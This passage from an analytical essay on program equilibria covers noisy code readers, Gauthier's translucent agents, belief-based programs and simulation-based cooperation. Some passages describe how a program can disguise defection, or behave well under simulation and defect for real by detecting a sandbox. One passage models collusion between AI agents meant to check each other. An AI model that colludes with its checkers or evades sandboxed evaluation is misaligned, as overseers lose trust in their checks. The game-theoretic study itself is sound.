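In that case it can help if the readers make the same mistakes, because this makes it easier for the two agents to coordinate, although it also makes a second opinion less useful. If the readers always accept or reject together, as might happen if both agents use the same model, the agents never exploit each other by accident, and each earns aR + (1 − a)P, or 2.8 points at a = 0.9. The limit on f rises from 0.25 to 0.45 in the harsher game, though it falls slightly in the usual one.

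The condition on f covers only open defectors. If B can disguise a defecting program so that A's reader accepts it as often as a real cooperator, f equals a. At a = 0.9, the disguised program earns 4.6 points and the conditional cooperator earns 2.89, so the disguise would have to lower B's score by at least 1.71 points to deter B from defecting. If the disguise doesn't lower B's score, defection is profitable for every a above zero. A should therefore base f on the best program a rival could find, rather than on a library of ordinary defectors.

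B can also cheat slightly, for example with a program that defects in a tenth of the cases in which it would otherwise have cooperated. B gains from this unless the rate at which A's reader accepts the program falls from 90% to below about 85%. A reader that can recognise a program that always defects may easily miss a small random chance of defection.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, it can find another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. They prove that if both players can do this, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a rival on a fixed set of inputs lets it deviate undetected, because it can behave well on those inputs and defect on all others.

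### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier asked a similar question about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who defect whenever doing so benefits them, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return. He argued that people are translucent to each other, meaning that they can guess each other's dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

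Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let m be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let e be the probability that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. In all other meetings both sides earn P. The average earnings are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{constrained:}\quad & P + rm(R-P) - (1-r)e(P-S)\\ \text{straightforward:}\quad & P + re(T-P).\end{aligned}$$

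Constrained maximisers do better when

$$\frac{m}{e} > \frac{T-P}{R-P} + \frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{P-S}{R-P}.$$

This is Gauthier's condition with the payoffs used here. In the usual game, successful recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is. In the harsher game, the ratio must exceed 7.5 and 51.5, respectively.

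The formula omits the case where only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) extends the argument to include accidental exploitation. The noisy-reader condition above also accounts for such exploitation, but it assumes that nearly everyone else is a conditional cooperator. Combining that condition with Gauthier's mixed population gives the following limits on false acceptance when a = 0.9.

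| Conditional cooperators in the population | Highest f, S = 0 | Highest f, S = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 47% | 25% |
| Half | 38% | 6.6% |
| A tenth | 15% | 1.0% |

In the bottom right case, where most rivals defect and being exploited causes a large loss, conditional cooperation does worse than always defecting if the reader accepts even one defector in fifty.

Gauthier's argument has been controversial even for fully transparent agents. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two competing arguments that Gauthier presents about such agents, one for straightforward maximisation and one, which Gauthier accepts, for constrained maximisation. The first takes other people's cooperation as given, so defecting looks better. In the notation above, this means q equals p. Gauthier replies that transparent people would see the disposition to defect and withhold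 their cooperation, which makes q much lower than p.

Another common objection is that a rational person who has gained someone's trust still has a reason to defect when it is time to act. This objection has less force in a program game, because A can't change its program's move after submitting the code. It regains force if the program calls a language model to decide during the game, since the model may not follow the policy that A described.

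Franssen objects that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single agent entering a population of people who follow rules rather than choose rationally. Programs follow rules once their owners have submitted them, so the population calculation suits a tournament in which the other entries are already fixed. But if B chooses its program after studying A's, A can't treat B's behaviour as fixed and needs a program that does well even against B's best reply. Programs that can disguise themselves without penalty then become a serious problem again.

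Critch and colleagues discuss later work in which translucency gives players more opportunities to cooperate. That work assumes common knowledge that everyone is rational, including in situations that never arise. Critch and colleagues warn that this assumption may be unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions.

### Programs that act on uncertain beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Each program received a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief gave each of the eight programs a probability of being the opponent. The program then worked out which of the eight it would cooperate with, and cooperated if their total probability was at least its caution level.

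The researchers generated behavioural beliefs, which gave more weight to programs whose moves resembled the actual opponent's, and syntactic beliefs, which gave more weight to programs with similar code. Transparency was the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a belief removed. Eight equally likely programs give three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 means that beliefs removed about 1.4 bits on average.

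For each combination of transparency and caution, the researchers calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural beliefs | Syntactic beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
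| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Outcomes changed abruptly at these thresholds. With a caution level of 0.8 and behavioural beliefs, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling between programs. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponent exactly, so refusing at the slightest doubt ruled out cooperation almost everywhere.

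With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. Adding two programs designed to single out DupocBot or CupodBot lowered the share to 97.5%. But DupocBot is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation when it acts on a belief about which program it faces, because the actual opponent may not be one of the programs it has verified.

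A can't use these thresholds to decide how confident its reader should be. The beliefs came from a formula rather than a language model, and the formula always gave the actual opponent at least as much weight as any other program. An overconfident reader can settle on the wrong program, but the formula could only produce beliefs that were too vague. The results also depend on the library of eight programs and on an assumption about the unsolved question of proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

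Duclaux and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other, and they don't assume that more cooperation is better. The designer of such a system may want the agents to know less about each other, so that each has enough doubt to refuse to cooperate.

### Running the rival's program

A can also deal with doubt by simulating its opponent. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the move. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, because the chain of simulations ends when one cooperates outright, and every earlier program in the chain copies that move. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 19 simulations on average.

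In the terms used for noisy readers, the program has a = 1 and f = ε. When ε = 0.05, an open defector earns 1.2 points against it, much less than the 3 from cooperating. The program itself earns 0.95 against the defector, or 0.45 if S = −10, so it accepts a small, known risk in place of DupocBot's guarantee. It also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, earning 3 against them when it could earn 5 by defecting.

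Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation also works on opponents whose programs are too opaque for proofs. Misleading names and comments have no effect, because A observes what B's program does. B's program could still behave well in the simulation and defect in the real game if it could distinguish the two. In their construction it can't, just as a player in a repeated game with a random ending can't tell which round is the last. A real sandbox may not prevent this, since a program could detect differences in timing or in the files it can access.

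Simulation becomes harder with more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the tenth level alone has about 600 simulations. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence sets a maximum depth, and each simulated program receives a shorter part of it, so the process almost surely ends. With this shared randomness, simulation can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against the others. Without it, simulation cannot support some outcomes that text-comparing programs, such as CliqueBot's relatives, can.

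If B's program calls a language model, each simulation may need another call, and the model may answer differently each time. A would again be estimating a probability from samples, but at least the samples would show B's behaviour rather than a reader's opinion about it.

A can also combine reading and running. Lin and colleagues give a language model the source code of the opponent's policy and have it write a program in response. They run and test the program, then return the results and its score to the model, which revises the program and tries again. If the model has misread the opponent's code, a low score can reveal the mistake without anyone asking how confident the model was. Lin and colleagues report good results in coordination games and in a cooperative food-gathering task. Players in those settings gain by working together, so the results don't show how the method would cope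 with a rival that tries to be misread.
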